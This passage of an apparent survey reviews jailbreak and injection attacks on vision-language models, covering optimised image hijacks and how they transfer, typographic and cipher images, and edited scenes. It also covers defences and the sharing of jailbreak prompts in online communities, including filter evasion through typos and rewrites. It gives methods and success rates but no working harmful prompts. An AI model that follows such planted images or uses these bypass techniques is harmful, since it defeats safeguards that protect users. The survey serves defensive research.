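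All four attacks succeeded more than 80% of the time. For the first two to count as successes, the sentence had to match exactly, and the email command had to be valid and contain the user's text. Bailey and colleagues tested these attacks on 1,000 user instructions that they had not used to make the images. LLaVA had no mailbox in the experiment, so the result shows only that an image can make a model write the command. A product would still have to execute it. Otherwise, this is the poster attack from the background section, using pixels that nobody can read.

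The Eiffel Tower image also shows that an attacker with gradients can work around the modality gap without closing it. Another team had found that the gap prevented them from giving an image the same internal vectors as a written instruction, and Bailey and colleagues got the same result in informal tests. They instead optimised the image until LLaVA's outputs matched its outputs for the written instruction.

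### The failure to transfer

All of these attacks used the target model's weights. Qi and colleagues also tried their images on other models, and toxic outputs increased in all six pairings. An image made on MiniGPT-4 raised the rate of toxic outputs from 34% to 58% on InstructBLIP, which like MiniGPT-4 is built on Vicuna, but only from 9% to 18% on LLaVA. For each pair, the researchers reported the strongest of their four images. A toxic continuation is also a less serious failure than a useful answer to a harmful request.

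The largest test of transfer came a year later, from a team that included two of the image-hijack researchers. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, attacked and tested more than 40 open VLMs, including 18 they had built by combining different image encoders with different language models. They made images against 30 of the models individually and against three groups of eight models together. Claude 3 Opus scored the responses for being both harmful and practically useful to someone with a harmful aim.

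Every image worked on the models it was made for, and safety training in the underlying language model did not noticeably slow the attack. But the images had little or no effect on any other model, even one with the same encoder or language model. An image optimised against eight models at once defeated all eight but failed on every model outside the group.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tested an easier case, transfer between nearly identical models. They started four models from the same components and gave three of them extra training data. An image made on the fourth raised the harmfulness score of the other three from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with about 88% on the model it was made for. They also attacked a model after one pass through its training data and tried the image on later versions of the same model. By the third pass the score had dropped to about 40%, not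 far above the model's 30% with no attack.

Some developers train the projector alone before training it together with the language model, and others train both together from the start. Images made on a model trained the second way had no effect on a model trained the first way, even though the two models otherwise matched. Schaeffer and colleagues think this suggests that transfer depends heavily on how the image vectors enter the language model. When they optimised an image against eight close relatives of a target at once, it reached nearly the maximum score on the target, but this attack also failed when the target's projector had first been trained alone.

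They tentatively suggest that optimised images transfer poorly because there are so many possible images. They worked with larger pictures than Qi and colleagues, and put the number of possible images at about 10^2,000,000, against at most 10^100 possible texts for GCG. With so many candidates, a search would soon find an image that exploits peculiarities of the model being attacked rather than a weakness that other models share. This would also explain why defeating eight models took about as many steps as defeating one.

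Niu, Ren and colleagues (2024) claimed that images made on three versions of MiniGPT-4 also jailbroke LLaVA and other open models. Schaeffer and colleagues doubt this because Niu's team counted any response that did not open with a standard refusal phrase as a success, even nonsense, and did not report how often the same requests succeeded without the attack. When Schaeffer's team took the prompt from a published example of transfer and sent it to LLaVA without an image, the model gave a nearly identical harmful answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2024), whose tests included the commercial model GPT-4V, had separately confirmed that images from Qi's and Bailey's teams transferred poorly.

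These searches may have failed because they were too weak, a doubt that Carlini and colleagues also raised about text attacks. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They don't claim that transferable images are impossible, and they lacked the computing power to try more sophisticated methods. They suggest that progress would probably need tighter constraints on the image, not just attacking more models at once.

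### UltraBreak's reply

*Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (Cui, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents UltraBreak, a method that optimises an image using gradients from one open model and then tries it on others. The researchers attribute overfitting in earlier images to two causes. The search could set each pixel freely, so it settled on fragile patterns that worked on only one model. It also aimed at an exact sequence of words, so it rewarded whatever made that model produce that phrasing.

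UltraBreak repeatedly shifts, rotates and resizes the image during optimisation, so only patterns that survive these changes are useful, and it penalises pixel-level noise. The optimisation target is an answer with the right meaning rather than a fixed wording. The resulting images contain letter-like shapes, which Cui and colleagues suggest transfer to other models because most VLMs learn to read text in pictures.

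Tests that removed one part of the method at a time support this account. On 315 harmful requests from the SafeBench benchmark, an image made without the restrictions succeeded 90% of the time on the model it was made for, but 52% on average on four others. With the full method, which includes the restrictions, the rates were 82% and 72%. One would expect this pattern if the unrestricted image had overfitted to the model it was made for.

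The attack also rewords each request to push the model towards compliance, so part of its success could come from the wording. Cui and colleagues measured this by sending the reworded requests without the image. The table gives attack success rates on AdvBench, a set of about 500 harmful instructions. UltraBreak's image was made using the first model in the table.

| Model | Plain request | Reworded request, no image | Reworded request with image |
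|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 0% | 10% | 73% |
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 2% | 10% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2% | 2% | 30% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 21% | 91% | 93% |

For LLaVA, the wording accounted for almost all of the effect. The image clearly mattered for the other models, including GLM, which comes from a different developer and model family than the Qwen model the image was made on. These tests also avoid the main faults in the earlier claims of transfer, since they include rates without the attack and use a judge model that checks for actual harmful content. A second measure, which scores how specific and convincing an answer is on a scale from 0 to 1, rose from 0.02 to 0.55 for Qwen-VL-Chat, but only to 0.19 for GLM.

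The comparison with older attacks is less convincing. In the SafeBench test, UMK, an earlier method that optimises an image and a text together, had a 98% success rate on the model it was optimised for and 20% on the others, where plain requests reached 41%. That agrees with what Schaeffer and colleagues found, on newer models. But Qi and colleagues' method reached only 1% on the model it was optimised for, where plain requests reached 18%. Every image in Schaeffer's study had worked on the model it was optimised for, so something may have gone wrong when Cui's team reproduced Qi's attack, and UltraBreak's lead over it is weak evidence that UltraBreak is better.

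### Results on commercial models

Cui and colleagues also tested five closed models, using a subset of requests that left out the most harmful ones. On the three that were small or older products, attack success rose from 26% to 39% (GPT-4.1 nano), from 28% to 42% (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) and from 6% to 16% (Claude 3 Haiku). Judging by the percentages, each model was probably tested on about 50 requests. With samples that small, chance could explain any one of these increases, though it is less likely to explain all three. The researchers did not report testing the wording alone on these models, so it is unknown how much the image contributed.

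The effect nearly disappeared on two larger models, both of which now have successors. GPT-5 went from 24% to 26%, a difference of about one request. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 30% to 20%, so the attack may have made it more cautious.

Cui and colleagues attribute this to size, because the model they optimised on is far smaller than GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5. They have some evidence from open Qwen models, where transfer generally improved when they used a larger model to make the image and got worse as the target grew. If that trend continues, someone with enough computing power to optimise on a very large open model might do better. But GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also differ from the open targets in their safety training and possibly in filters around the model, and the experiment can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of size.

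The evidence against transfer to commercial models is also specifically about jailbreaks. Schaeffer and colleagues list several earlier attacks that made models misidentify what a picture shows, and these did transfer to other models. One of them targeted Google's Bard. It is easier to make a model mistake one object for another than to make it write usable instructions for a crime, but a wrong description could still do harm in a product that acts on it.

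### Who is exposed when weights are public

An optimised image adds little for someone who runs an open model on her own computer, because she has the weights and could retrain the model to stop refusing. Schaeffer and colleagues cite work in which even harmless further training weakened refusals. The people at risk are the users of products that other companies build on public weights. If the travel company's assistant ran on an unmodified open model, the stranger could download the same weights and optimise his poster against them directly, so the attack would not need to transfer from another model.

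Training the model further gives a company some protection, since the images in Schaeffer's study became less effective with each additional round of training. This protection is unreliable because an attacker who guesses roughly what the company did could train several variants and attack them together, the approach that brought scores on the target close to the maximum. Training the projector separately defeated even this approach, but only in one experiment, with one family of models and an attack that lacked UltraBreak's refinements.

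Qi and colleagues also tried cleaning the image first, using a method that adds noise to each picture and has an image-generating model restore it. For the image with no limit on its changes, this cut toxic outputs from 66% to between 31% and 34%, about the level with no attack. It worked less well on the image closest to an ordinary photograph, the kind a stranger would send, where it cut toxic outputs from 54% to between 38% and 50%, depending on the amount of noise.

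Experience with image classifiers gives little reason to expect a complete fix. Bailey and colleagues point to a standard test in which models classify small pictures that an attacker has altered within a fixed limit. Between October 2020 and August 2023, the best published accuracy rose only from 66% to 71%.

A user who wants a commercial assistant to answer one forbidden question has simpler options than optimising an image. On the SafeBench requests, UltraBreak had an average success rate of 71% on the five open models it was not optimised for. FigStep, which writes each request into a picture and needs no gradients, averaged 67%.

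## Experiments with meaningful images: text, symbols and scenes

FigStep needs no gradients because its pictures carry meaning. Attacks of this kind exploit an ability that developers want a VLM to have. Since 2023, researchers have moved from lettering to symbols, edited scenes and picture puzzles. They have also begun to compare each attack with a text-only version, which is the only way to tell whether the picture matters or just the disguise. (In an injection such as the stranger's poster, the picture competes with the user's instructions, whereas in a jailbreak the two work together.)

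### Requests written as pictures

In *FigStep*, Gong, Ran and colleagues (2023) tested their attack on six open VLMs using 500 harmful questions. The attack succeeded on an average of 82.5% of the questions, compared with 44.8% when the same questions were typed as text. The researchers tried each question five times, counted it as a success if any try worked, and judged the responses by hand.

The increase varied widely between models. On a version of MiniGPT-4 built on Llama 2, a language model with strict safety training, the rate rose from 23.8% to 82.6%. On a version built on Vicuna-13B, it rose only from 83.4% to 85.2%, because that model already seldom refused. CogVLM had the largest increase, from 8.2% to 87.0%, but its starting rate was low mainly because it often failed to understand questions that came without a picture, and the researchers counted its confused replies as harmless.

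FigStep also rewords each request, so that the model continues an unfinished text instead of answering a question. To separate the effect of the wording from that of the picture, Gong and colleagues tried several combinations on 50 questions:

| Version of the request | LLaVA-1.5-13B | MiniGPT-4 (Llama 2) | CogVLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question, typed | 32% | 18% | 10% |
| All of FigStep's wording, typed | 60% | 30% | 0% |
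| Plain question in a picture, with a typed request to answer it | 0% | 26% | 4% |
| FigStep | 92% | 90% | 82% |

The second and fourth rows contain the same words, so the picture mattered. But the third row shows that moving a question into a picture achieved little by itself.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) built a larger test, *MM-SafetyBench*, from 1,680 questions in 13 subject areas. They moved each question's key phrase into three images, making 5,040 image-text pairs. On LLaVA-1.5-7B, the average attack success rate was 41.0% for the original typed questions, 45.4% with generated pictures, 71.5% with images of the phrase as text, and 72.1% with images combining the picture and the text.

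Those averages understate the effect of lettering on the more serious requests. Five of the 13 areas concern politics or legal, financial and health advice, and LLaVA already "failed" 88% of the typed questions in them. In the other eight areas, which include fraud, malware and physical harm, the average failure rate was 11% for typed questions, 16% with generated pictures and 55% with lettering.

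### Why lettering works less well now

Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues reran both attacks on six newer models in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. They used requests from HarmBench, a standard set of harmful tasks, and again allowed five tries. FigStep succeeded on 3.8% of requests on GPT-5.2, 10.1% on both Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and 11.3% on Qwen3-VL-32B. It still succeeded on 45.9% on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 49.1% on Qwen3-VL-235B.

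The MM-SafetyBench method that combines a picture with lettering produced a different ranking. It reached 60.8% on Qwen3-VL-32B, which had resisted FigStep, but only 11.5% on Claude Haiku 4.5, which had not. A low score for one kind of lettering therefore doesn't guarantee a low score for another. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those from 2023 because the requests and judges differ. All the makers of the commercial models have since released newer ones.

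One reason for the decline may be that models now read text in images well enough for their text training to apply. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* describes a test of ten open models on 472 harmful subjects. Each picture came with a neutral typed question asking how to carry out the activity in it. Refusal rates ranged from 62% to 100% across the models when the picture contained the harmful request in writing, and from 10% to 93% when it showed a harmful scene. All ten models refused written requests more often than scenes. InternVL3.5-8B, for example, refused 89% of the written requests and 58% of the scenes.

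If that explanation is right, an attacker would do better with pictures whose harmful content isn't written out.

### Four attacks and their text twins

Azulay's team designed four such attacks. In the visual cipher, a request appears as a row of symbols, with a picture key that matches symbols to words. The text version uses invented words instead of symbols, and its key is typed.

Visual object replacement replaces a dangerous object in a scene with an everyday one, such as a banana. The surroundings still suggest the original object. Visual text replacement replaces a harmful word with a harmless one on things like book covers and film posters, where the design reveals the original word. These two attacks share a text-only version, which makes the same kind of word replacement in ordinary sentences. The fourth attack, the visual analogy riddle, replaces each telltale concept with a picture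 puzzle, and its text-only version describes the puzzle in words. In all four, the typed text instructs the model to work out the hidden meaning before it carries out the task.

The tests covered 159 HarmBench requests. Three models (Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5) rated each response as a refusal, a misunderstanding, partial compliance or full compliance. The majority rating stood, or the lowest rating if all three judges disagreed. Only full compliance counted as success.

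The judges agreed unanimously on 84.3% of 3,975 runs and split between refusal and full compliance in only 24. That is reassuring about the clearest cases, but two of the judges were also targets, so they rated their own answers. The agreement figure also may not cover all four attacks, because 3,975 equals 159 requests × 5 tries × 5 models, the size of a single attack's test. According to an appendix on text replacement, partial compliance counts as success, which contradicts the main text and could inflate the rates for that attack.

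The table gives the success rates of the text version and the image version, in that order. Azulay and colleagues report no text-riddle results for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Model | Cipher | Object replacement | Text replacement | Riddle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10.7% → 40.9% | 8.1% → 4.1% | 8.1% → 12.9% | 39.6% → 13.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% → 8.2% | 16.9% → 11.5% | 16.9% → 14.4% | 24.5% → 13.2% |
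| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% → 97.5% | 58.8% → 52.0% | 58.8% → 32.8% | 67.9% → 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15.1% → 14.5% | 19.0% → 45.6% | 19.0% → 48.6% | not given → 6.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 86.8% → 86.2% | 29.5% → 35.6% | 29.5% → 51.5% | 51.6% → 29.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 84.9% → 87.4% | 39.0% → 41.1% | 39.0% → 58.1% | 62.3% → 38.4% |

The image version did better in 11 of the 23 comparisons. Some of those differences are small. GPT-5.2's results on the cipher, 8.2% against 5.7%, represent 13 requests against 9, most of them for misinformation. But in five cases, spread over four models, the image added 19 points or more, which is hard to attribute to chance. The largest difference was for Claude Haiku 4.5 on the cipher, 40.9% against 10.7%.

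The text riddles succeeded more often than the picture riddles on every model tested with both. The riddle column also uses a different scoring rule. The researchers tried every combination of several candidate puzzles and counted a request as a success if any combination worked. A request with four hidden concepts could get as many as 3⁴ = 81 attempts, so the riddle rates aren't comparable with those for the other attacks.

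Azulay and colleagues say their attacks outperform earlier ones. This is true for most of the models, but on Claude Haiku 4.5 the earlier FigStep attack scored 45.9%, compared with 40.9% for their visual cipher.

### What five tries do to a success rate

The cipher rates for Claude Haiku 4.5 would look much lower if each request had only one try. Suppose that the tries are independent, that all requests are equally hard, and that each try succeeds with probability p. Then the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − (1 − p)⁵. Working backwards from the two published rates gives

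p = 1 − (1 − 0.409)^(1/5) ≈ 10% for the image version

p = 1 − (1 − 0.107)^(1/5) ≈ 2.2% for the text version

The paper also reports results for individual tries, which can be used to check this. Averaged over all five tries, Haiku complied fully 13.5% of the time with the image cipher and 3.9% with the text cipher. Under the same two assumptions, those averages would give best-of-five rates of 52% and 18%, well above the actual 40.9% and 10.7%.

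The assumptions fail because successes cluster on particular requests. In the extreme case, a model that always answered half of the requests and never answered the rest would have a success rate of 50% after one try and still 50% after five. Haiku was somewhere between that and the independent case. The image cipher succeeded on 73% of cybercrime requests but 26% of those about chemical and biological weapons, so the requests were not equally hard. A second try is also not independent of the first, because it gives the same model the same task. Azulay's team changed the symbols each time, which probably made the tries more varied than exact repetition would have.

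FigStep's results follow the same pattern. On LLaVA, it succeeded on 82% of questions with one try and 94% with ten. If each try had an independent 82% chance of success, almost no questions would have failed all ten.

For Haiku, the choice of measure makes little difference to the comparison between image and text. On the first try, the rates were 15.1% and 4.4%, a ratio of 3.4, compared with 3.8 for best-of-five. The choice matters more for judging how dangerous the attack is. An attacker who can keep trying cares about the best of many attempts, but the single-try rate may be a better guide if the company suspends accounts after repeated violations.

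### Is it the picture or the puzzle?

A text twin isolates the effect of the image only if both versions are equally hard to decode. The cipher versions weren't. The following figures are averages over all tries:

| Model and cipher | Refused | Misunderstood | Partly complied | Fully complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, text | 95.2% | 0.6% | 0.3% | 3.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, image | 45.8% | 37.2% | 3.5% | 13.5% |
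| Qwen3-VL-32B, text | 33.0% | 2.0% | 5.5% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B, image | 20.3% | 12.8% | 5.3% | 61.6% |

Haiku read the text cipher almost perfectly and refused nearly all the requests written in it. With the image cipher, refusals fell by 49 percentage points, but misunderstandings accounted for three-quarters of that drop and full compliance for only about 10 points. Excluding misunderstood responses, Haiku complied fully with 21% of the image requests and 4% of the text requests. The image cipher worked better even though it was harder to read, which is evidence of a real gap between the modalities.

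Qwen3-VL-32B also refused the image version less often, but misunderstandings kept its two success rates nearly equal. The paper warns that attacks that now fail because of poor visual reasoning may become more effective as models improve, and these figures somewhat support that warning.

The difficulty of decoding may itself explain Haiku's result by weakening refusal, in which case an equally hard text cipher would work just as well. The experiment can't rule this out, but a test with several text ciphers of increasing difficulty could, as could one with a picture cipher that models read as easily as typed words.

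The text cipher already succeeded on 85% to 89% of requests to Gemini 3 Flash and the two Qwen models, so their safety training had missed disguised requests in general. Results from the replacement attacks are harder to interpret than those from the cipher, because a scene and a sentence don't contain the same clues. In the replacement tests, the judges classed roughly half to two-thirds of the Qwen models' responses as misunderstandings, whichever version the models received.

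Studies that match requests across formats have produced conflicting results. *Omni-Safety under Cross-Modality Conflict* (2026) reports a gap between requests made in a single modality and requests split across modalities, based on 520 harmful queries whose content stayed the same in every format. Qwen2.5-Omni-7B refused more than 90% of requests made in a single modality, but about 75% of those split between text and an image or video. MiniCPM-o-2.6 refused only about 50% of the split requests. This suggests that Qwen's weakness lies in combining the parts of a request rather than in processing images.

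*Same Model, Different Weakness* (Ford, Van Doren and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks with images succeeded about as often overall as text-only attacks (24.4% against 26.0%). The researchers, who work at the data-annotation company Appen, used 363 scenarios written by 26 experienced testers. Each scenario had a text-only version and a version with an image. They ran both versions in English and Mexican Spanish on Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, Pixtral Large and Qwen Omni. Nine native speakers of each language rated how harmful the responses were, without knowing which model or version they came from. In English, attacks on Pixtral Large succeeded less often with images (45.5%) than without (55.4%), while the two rates differed by less than two points for each of the other three models.

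This is good evidence against the idea that attaching any picture makes a current model easier to jailbreak, but it is weaker evidence about meaningful pictures, because in 211 of the 363 image versions the harmful part was still in the typed text and the picture was harmless. Only 63 paired a harmful picture with a harmless or ambiguous caption, and an average over the whole set could easily hide their results. The researchers also counted any response rated above "not at all harmful" as a success, which is a much lower standard than full compliance.

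Ford and colleagues compared languages and found that verbal tricks such as role-play were less effective in Spanish, while attacks with explicit visual content were more effective. They infer that models fail through different mechanisms for text and images, but they infer this only from the models' behaviour, without examining their activations.

The results show that certain models are vulnerable to certain kinds of image, and that a good score on text attacks doesn't indicate which kinds. They don't support a general rule that images get past safety training more easily than text.

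### What the models infer from an edited scene

A model could fail to refuse an edited scene because it misses the danger, or because it recognises the danger but doesn't act on it. Azulay's team investigated this in Qwen3-VL-8B with the logit lens, a method that converts the activations at each layer into the words the model would favour if that layer were the last. They used 20 pictures of dangerous objects and the same 20 pictures with the object replaced, and asked the model to describe the object in one word.

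With the edited pictures, words for the harmless substitute became stronger in the early and middle layers. In the later layers, where meaning forms, words such as "weapon" stayed prominent, while the harmless words dropped sharply and then recovered at the final layer. Maps of the image showed the harmless words concentrated on the new object and the dangerous words on its surroundings. The model seems to have inferred what the scene implied.

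The same team also found almost no refusal signal in Qwen3-VL-32B. Together, the two findings suggest that a model can infer a dangerous subject without starting to refuse. The researchers call the analysis preliminary. It combines results from two models of different sizes, and the logit lens, like a probe, can detect information that the model doesn't use.

Measurements of attention, which show how strongly a model draws on each token, are consistent with this explanation. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in the layers most involved in refusal, harmful words received 16.2% of the attention to text, while harmful parts of a picture received 3.0% of the attention to the image. The comparison is uneven because an image usually has far more tokens than a short request, so each token gets less attention. But the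 second figure comes from cases where the model failed to refuse, so low attention to the harmful part is a plausible cause of the failure.

In the study of ten open models, about 5 directions in the activations were enough to capture refusals of harmful text, while refusals of harmful pictures needed at least 50. Defences that adjust one or a few directions could therefore help much less against harmful pictures than against harmful text.

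### Checking the answer instead of the picture

A filter that inspects incoming pictures has to recognise every way of disguising harmful content. In 2023, Gong and colleagues described GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model with vision, as using text recognition to detect harmful pictures. They got past it by splitting the lettering into pieces that looked harmless separately. Such a filter has even less to detect in a cipher or an edited scene.

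*Text-Aware, Vision-Blind* (2026) reports that Gemini and GPT image editors blocked requests with harmful wording much more often than neutral requests about harmful pictures. When a picture contained violence or hate and the user only asked for something like better image quality, the editors blocked 24% and 22% of requests. The filters evidently responded more to the wording than to the picture. Improving a violent picture is less serious than writing weapon instructions, though, and some of these edits may be legitimate.

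All four of Azulay's attacks produce answers in ordinary language, so a classifier that reads the answer can ignore how the request was presented. The team tested this with Qwen3Guard-Stream, a small safety classifier with about 0.6 billion parameters. It flagged most responses that complied with the visual cipher and rarely flagged refusals. If a classifier this small catches most successful attacks, checking answers is probably the defence against disguised images that needs the least computing power.

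However, the test covered only one of the four attacks, and the researchers ran no image filter alongside it, so it doesn't measure how much more an output classifier catches than an image filter does. They also didn't check how often the classifier flags ordinary harmless answers. An attacker who knew about the classifier could ask for the answer in code as well. In one of the paper's examples, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave detailed criminal instructions before declining, so a product that shows text as the model writes it would have to stop the response partway.

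Text classifiers also can't check text that appears inside a generated image. *TYPO* (2026) tested Gemini 3.1 Flash Image with 400 harmful requests, asking once for a written answer and once for an image containing the text. The model complied more often when asked for an image, by an average of 43.8 percentage points. Each request was tried only once per format, but a gap that large is unlikely to be noise. A company whose assistant generates images would need to check the text in them.

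### Training on pictures, and what it costs

Output classifiers leave the model's own behaviour unchanged. The alternative is to include pictures in safety training, as Zong, Bohdal and colleagues did in 2024 with a dataset called VLGuard. Their paper's title describes safety "at (almost) no cost". VLGuard's test set has 442 unsafe pictures and 558 safe ones, according to *Jailbreaks on Vision Language Model via Multimodal Reasoning* (Noheria and Yao, 2026). Each safe picture comes with a harmless request and a harmful one. A model that responds only to the picture will therefore get one request in each pair wrong, and a model that reads only the text can miss the unsafe pictures.

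Noheria and Yao recorded unsafe responses from Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older model, to 34% of the unsafe pictures and 7% of the harmful requests about safe pictures. This would be expected if safety training had covered text better than images. But the exact percentages are not very reliable, because the researchers turned off Google's adjustable filters and classified responses by asking the model how confident it was that they were safe.

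*VLSBench* (2024) reports that LLaVA-1.5-7B did better on MM-SafetyBench after three kinds of safety training with images than after text-only safety training. The researchers suspected that the benchmark made it too easy for image-based training to do well. Most of its items introduce the picture with the same stock phrase, which was absent from the text-only training data, so a model could learn to be wary of the phrase without learning anything about dangerous pictures.

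Gatys and Palaskar's training for pointing and drawing requests is more persuasive on this point, because refusals also rose sharply on a test set that wasn't used in training. Azulay's team recommend adding visual jailbreaks to safety training but haven't tried it, so their work doesn't show whether a model trained against picture ciphers would also resist edited scenes.

A likely side effect is more refusals of harmless requests. In the study of ten open models, the models refused unrelated harmless questions 1% to 6% of the time with no picture, 4% to 42% with a harmful picture attached, and 11% to 60% when the picture contained harmful writing. Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest of the ten, refused most often with both kinds of picture. These figures don't show which part of the training caused this, but they do show that a model can become warier of pictures without becoming better at judging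 what the user wants.

Models may also learn to react to visual cues that have little to do with danger, much as some react to a blank attachment. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Hinojosa, Grange and Ghanem on hazards in physical settings, in which the refusal rate was 73% when part of a picture was circled in red and 42% when the same part was circled in white.

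## Observation of communities: how jailbreaks are shared and sold

People who want a forbidden answer can copy prompts that others have posted instead of designing their own attack. How long a copied prompt keeps working depends partly on who else has seen it, including the model's developer. Researchers measured this sharing in some detail for text prompts in 2023. Most of the evidence since then comes from journalists and companies that sell threat intelligence, and there is even less evidence about images.

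### What researchers collected in 2023

The fullest count, in *Do Anything Now*, covers December 2022 to December 2023. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) gathered 15,140 prompts and classed 1,405 of them as jailbreaks. Their 14 sources were three Reddit forums with many posts about ChatGPT, six Discord servers, three prompt-sharing websites and two existing datasets. Discord is a chat service divided into servers that people join through invitation links. To choose the servers, the researchers searched a public directory for "ChatGPT", looked through the 20 largest and kept the six with channels for collecting prompts.

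| Platform | Sources | Prompts collected | Jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 3 | 1,055 | 425 |
| Discord | 6 | 1,106 | 469 |
| Websites | 3 | 12,763 | 509 |
| Datasets | 2 | 216 | 2 |

The researchers identified jailbreaks mainly by users' own labels, such as a "jailbreak" tag on a post. Three people then checked a random sample of 200 jailbreaks and 200 ordinary prompts. Their agreement score was 0.925, where 1 is perfect agreement, but this doesn't measure how often users had labelled a prompt correctly.

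Jailbreaks made up 9.3% of the collection, but that share is a poor measure of how common they were in use. Every prompt the researchers kept from the largest Reddit forum was a jailbreak, but they took prompts of all kinds from the websites.

Of the 7,308 accounts that posted prompts, 803 posted jailbreaks, and 632 of those did so only once. Shen and colleagues conclude that most contributors were amateurs. But 28 accounts kept refining and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days, averaging nine prompts each. These 28 accounts, 3.5% of those that posted jailbreaks, may therefore have supplied about 250 prompts, nearly a fifth of the collection. The most active account shared 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over 250 days and quickly moved from GPT-3.5 to newer models such as GPT-4 and Google's Bard.

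The researchers counted accounts and did not try to identify the people behind them. A person who used different names on Reddit and Discord would count twice, so there could be even fewer regular authors.

### How far a prompt travels

Shen and colleagues also report 131 jailbreak "communities", meaning clusters of similar prompts. Two strangers who copied the same text would belong to one community. The researchers scored the similarity of each pair of prompts by how many single-character edits would turn one into the other, linked the pairs that scored above 0.5, and ran an algorithm that finds densely linked groups. About 4,500 of nearly a million possible pairs passed the threshold.

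More than 90% of the clusters contained fewer than nine prompts. On average, these small clusters appeared on two sources, came from two accounts and lasted 42 days. The larger ones averaged seven sources, 24 accounts and 208 days. Part of this difference is due to size alone, because each additional prompt can add a new account or a later date.

The researchers' tests only weakly support their suggestion that effective prompts spread while ineffective ones vanish. Without a jailbreak, GPT-3.5 answered 5% of their questions about illegal activity. Prompts from the 11 largest clusters raised this to 52% on average, and 129 prompts sampled from the smaller clusters raised it to 53%. Across all 13 subject areas, the large clusters did slightly better, at 69% against 64%. A prompt's popularity probably depends at least as much on when it appeared and who posted it as on how well it works.

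Sixteen of the 129 little-known prompts worked more than 95% of the time, so a developer who blocked only the famous prompts would have missed some of the most effective ones.

Jailbreaks usually appeared first on Reddit or Discord and reached the websites an average of 23 days later, so a developer who watched only the websites would usually have seen them late. The dates are of each prompt's first appearance in the 14 sources, and it may have circulated elsewhere earlier.

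One cluster of prompts took 109 days to get from Discord to the websites and 142 days to reach Reddit. Discord users had asked others not to post the prompts on public platforms, to avoid detection. The researchers found the Discord servers through a public directory, which would not list groups that admit only people they know. Those groups would be missing from the data, so prompts can probably stay private for longer than these figures suggest.

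Until September 2023, Reddit and Discord supplied at least 62% of the jailbreaks. From then on, websites supplied more than 75%. Shen and colleagues describe this as a change in users' habits, but the whole increase comes from one site, FlowGPT, because the other two websites have no prompts in the data after June.

The kind of prompt may have changed too. In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) went through the same collection and discarded 1,036 entries, all from FlowGPT, as role-play stories meant to draw out explicit content. These were not universal jailbreaks, because nobody could attach a different forbidden request to them. The team started from 3,219 entries labelled as jailbreaks, more than twice the number in the original paper, so the two counts can't be compared directly. After removing duplicates, they accepted only about a third of the entries as universal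 jailbreaks. Some of the apparent move to websites could therefore reflect a growing taste for explicit role-play rather than a migration of the people who write general jailbreaks.

### Why well-known prompts stop working

Shen and colleagues ran the prompts from the large clusters on three releases of GPT-3.5. The average success rate was 69% in March 2023 and 67% in June, but fell to 10% in November. The November release refused even to answer 1 + 1 when the question came with one of the blocked prompts, so it was evidently reacting to the jailbreak's text rather than the request. The researchers suspect that OpenAI had added an undisclosed safeguard.

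Small changes to the text got around the defense. When the researchers put typing errors into 5% of the words, the average success rate rose from 10% to 39%. They also had an earlier release of ChatGPT rewrite the prompts, which raised the rate to between 36% and 38%. ChatGPT refused less than 1% of these rewriting requests. An attacker typically needed fewer than ten rewrites to beat the original prompt's success rate.

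A separate detector can go out of date in the same way, as Piet and colleagues found using votes from JailbreakChat. According to Fortune (2023), visitors to the site could add their own jailbreaks, try other people's and vote on how well they worked. Piet's team recovered 188 archived snapshots of the vote counts from February to December 2023, covering 76 usable jailbreaks, and simulated which ones people would have chosen each day.

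Half of the simulated choices came from novices, who pick a jailbreak in proportion to its net votes v (upvotes minus downvotes). The other half came from experienced users, who pick in proportion to v′, the rate at which its net votes are rising. The chance of choosing jailbreak i on a given day is therefore

P(i) = ½ × vᵢ / Σv + ½ × v′ᵢ / Σv′

with negative values set to zero. Suppose the site lists only two jailbreaks. The older one has 500 votes and gains one a day, while the newer one has 100 and gains nine a day. Novices choose the older jailbreak 83% of the time and experienced users choose it 10% of the time, so its overall share is 47%. The newer jailbreak already has the larger share, with only a sixth of the votes.

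Piet and colleagues combined these simulated choices with about 900 jailbreaks from Shen's collection and 19,650 harmless requests from real conversations. They trained a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

A second version retrained itself every week on new requests, which it had itself labelled as harmless or malicious. With the alarm threshold set to flag 0.1% of harmless requests, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with about 4% for the fixed detector. Retraining on human labels did no better. This method works only while new jailbreaks resemble old ones, so that the detector's labels are mostly right. It also needs enough human-labelled data to start from. With one week of such data instead of a month, and the threshold set to flag 0.3% of harmless requests,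 it missed 2.7% of jailbreaks, compared with 4.5% for the fixed detector and 0.2% for a detector retrained each week on human labels.

If a service received a million requests and 1,000 were jailbreak attempts, the fixed detector would miss about 40 of them and the retrained one about 3. Each would also flag roughly 1,000 harmless requests. That is only about 0.1% of the harmless requests, but it would make about half of all alarms false.

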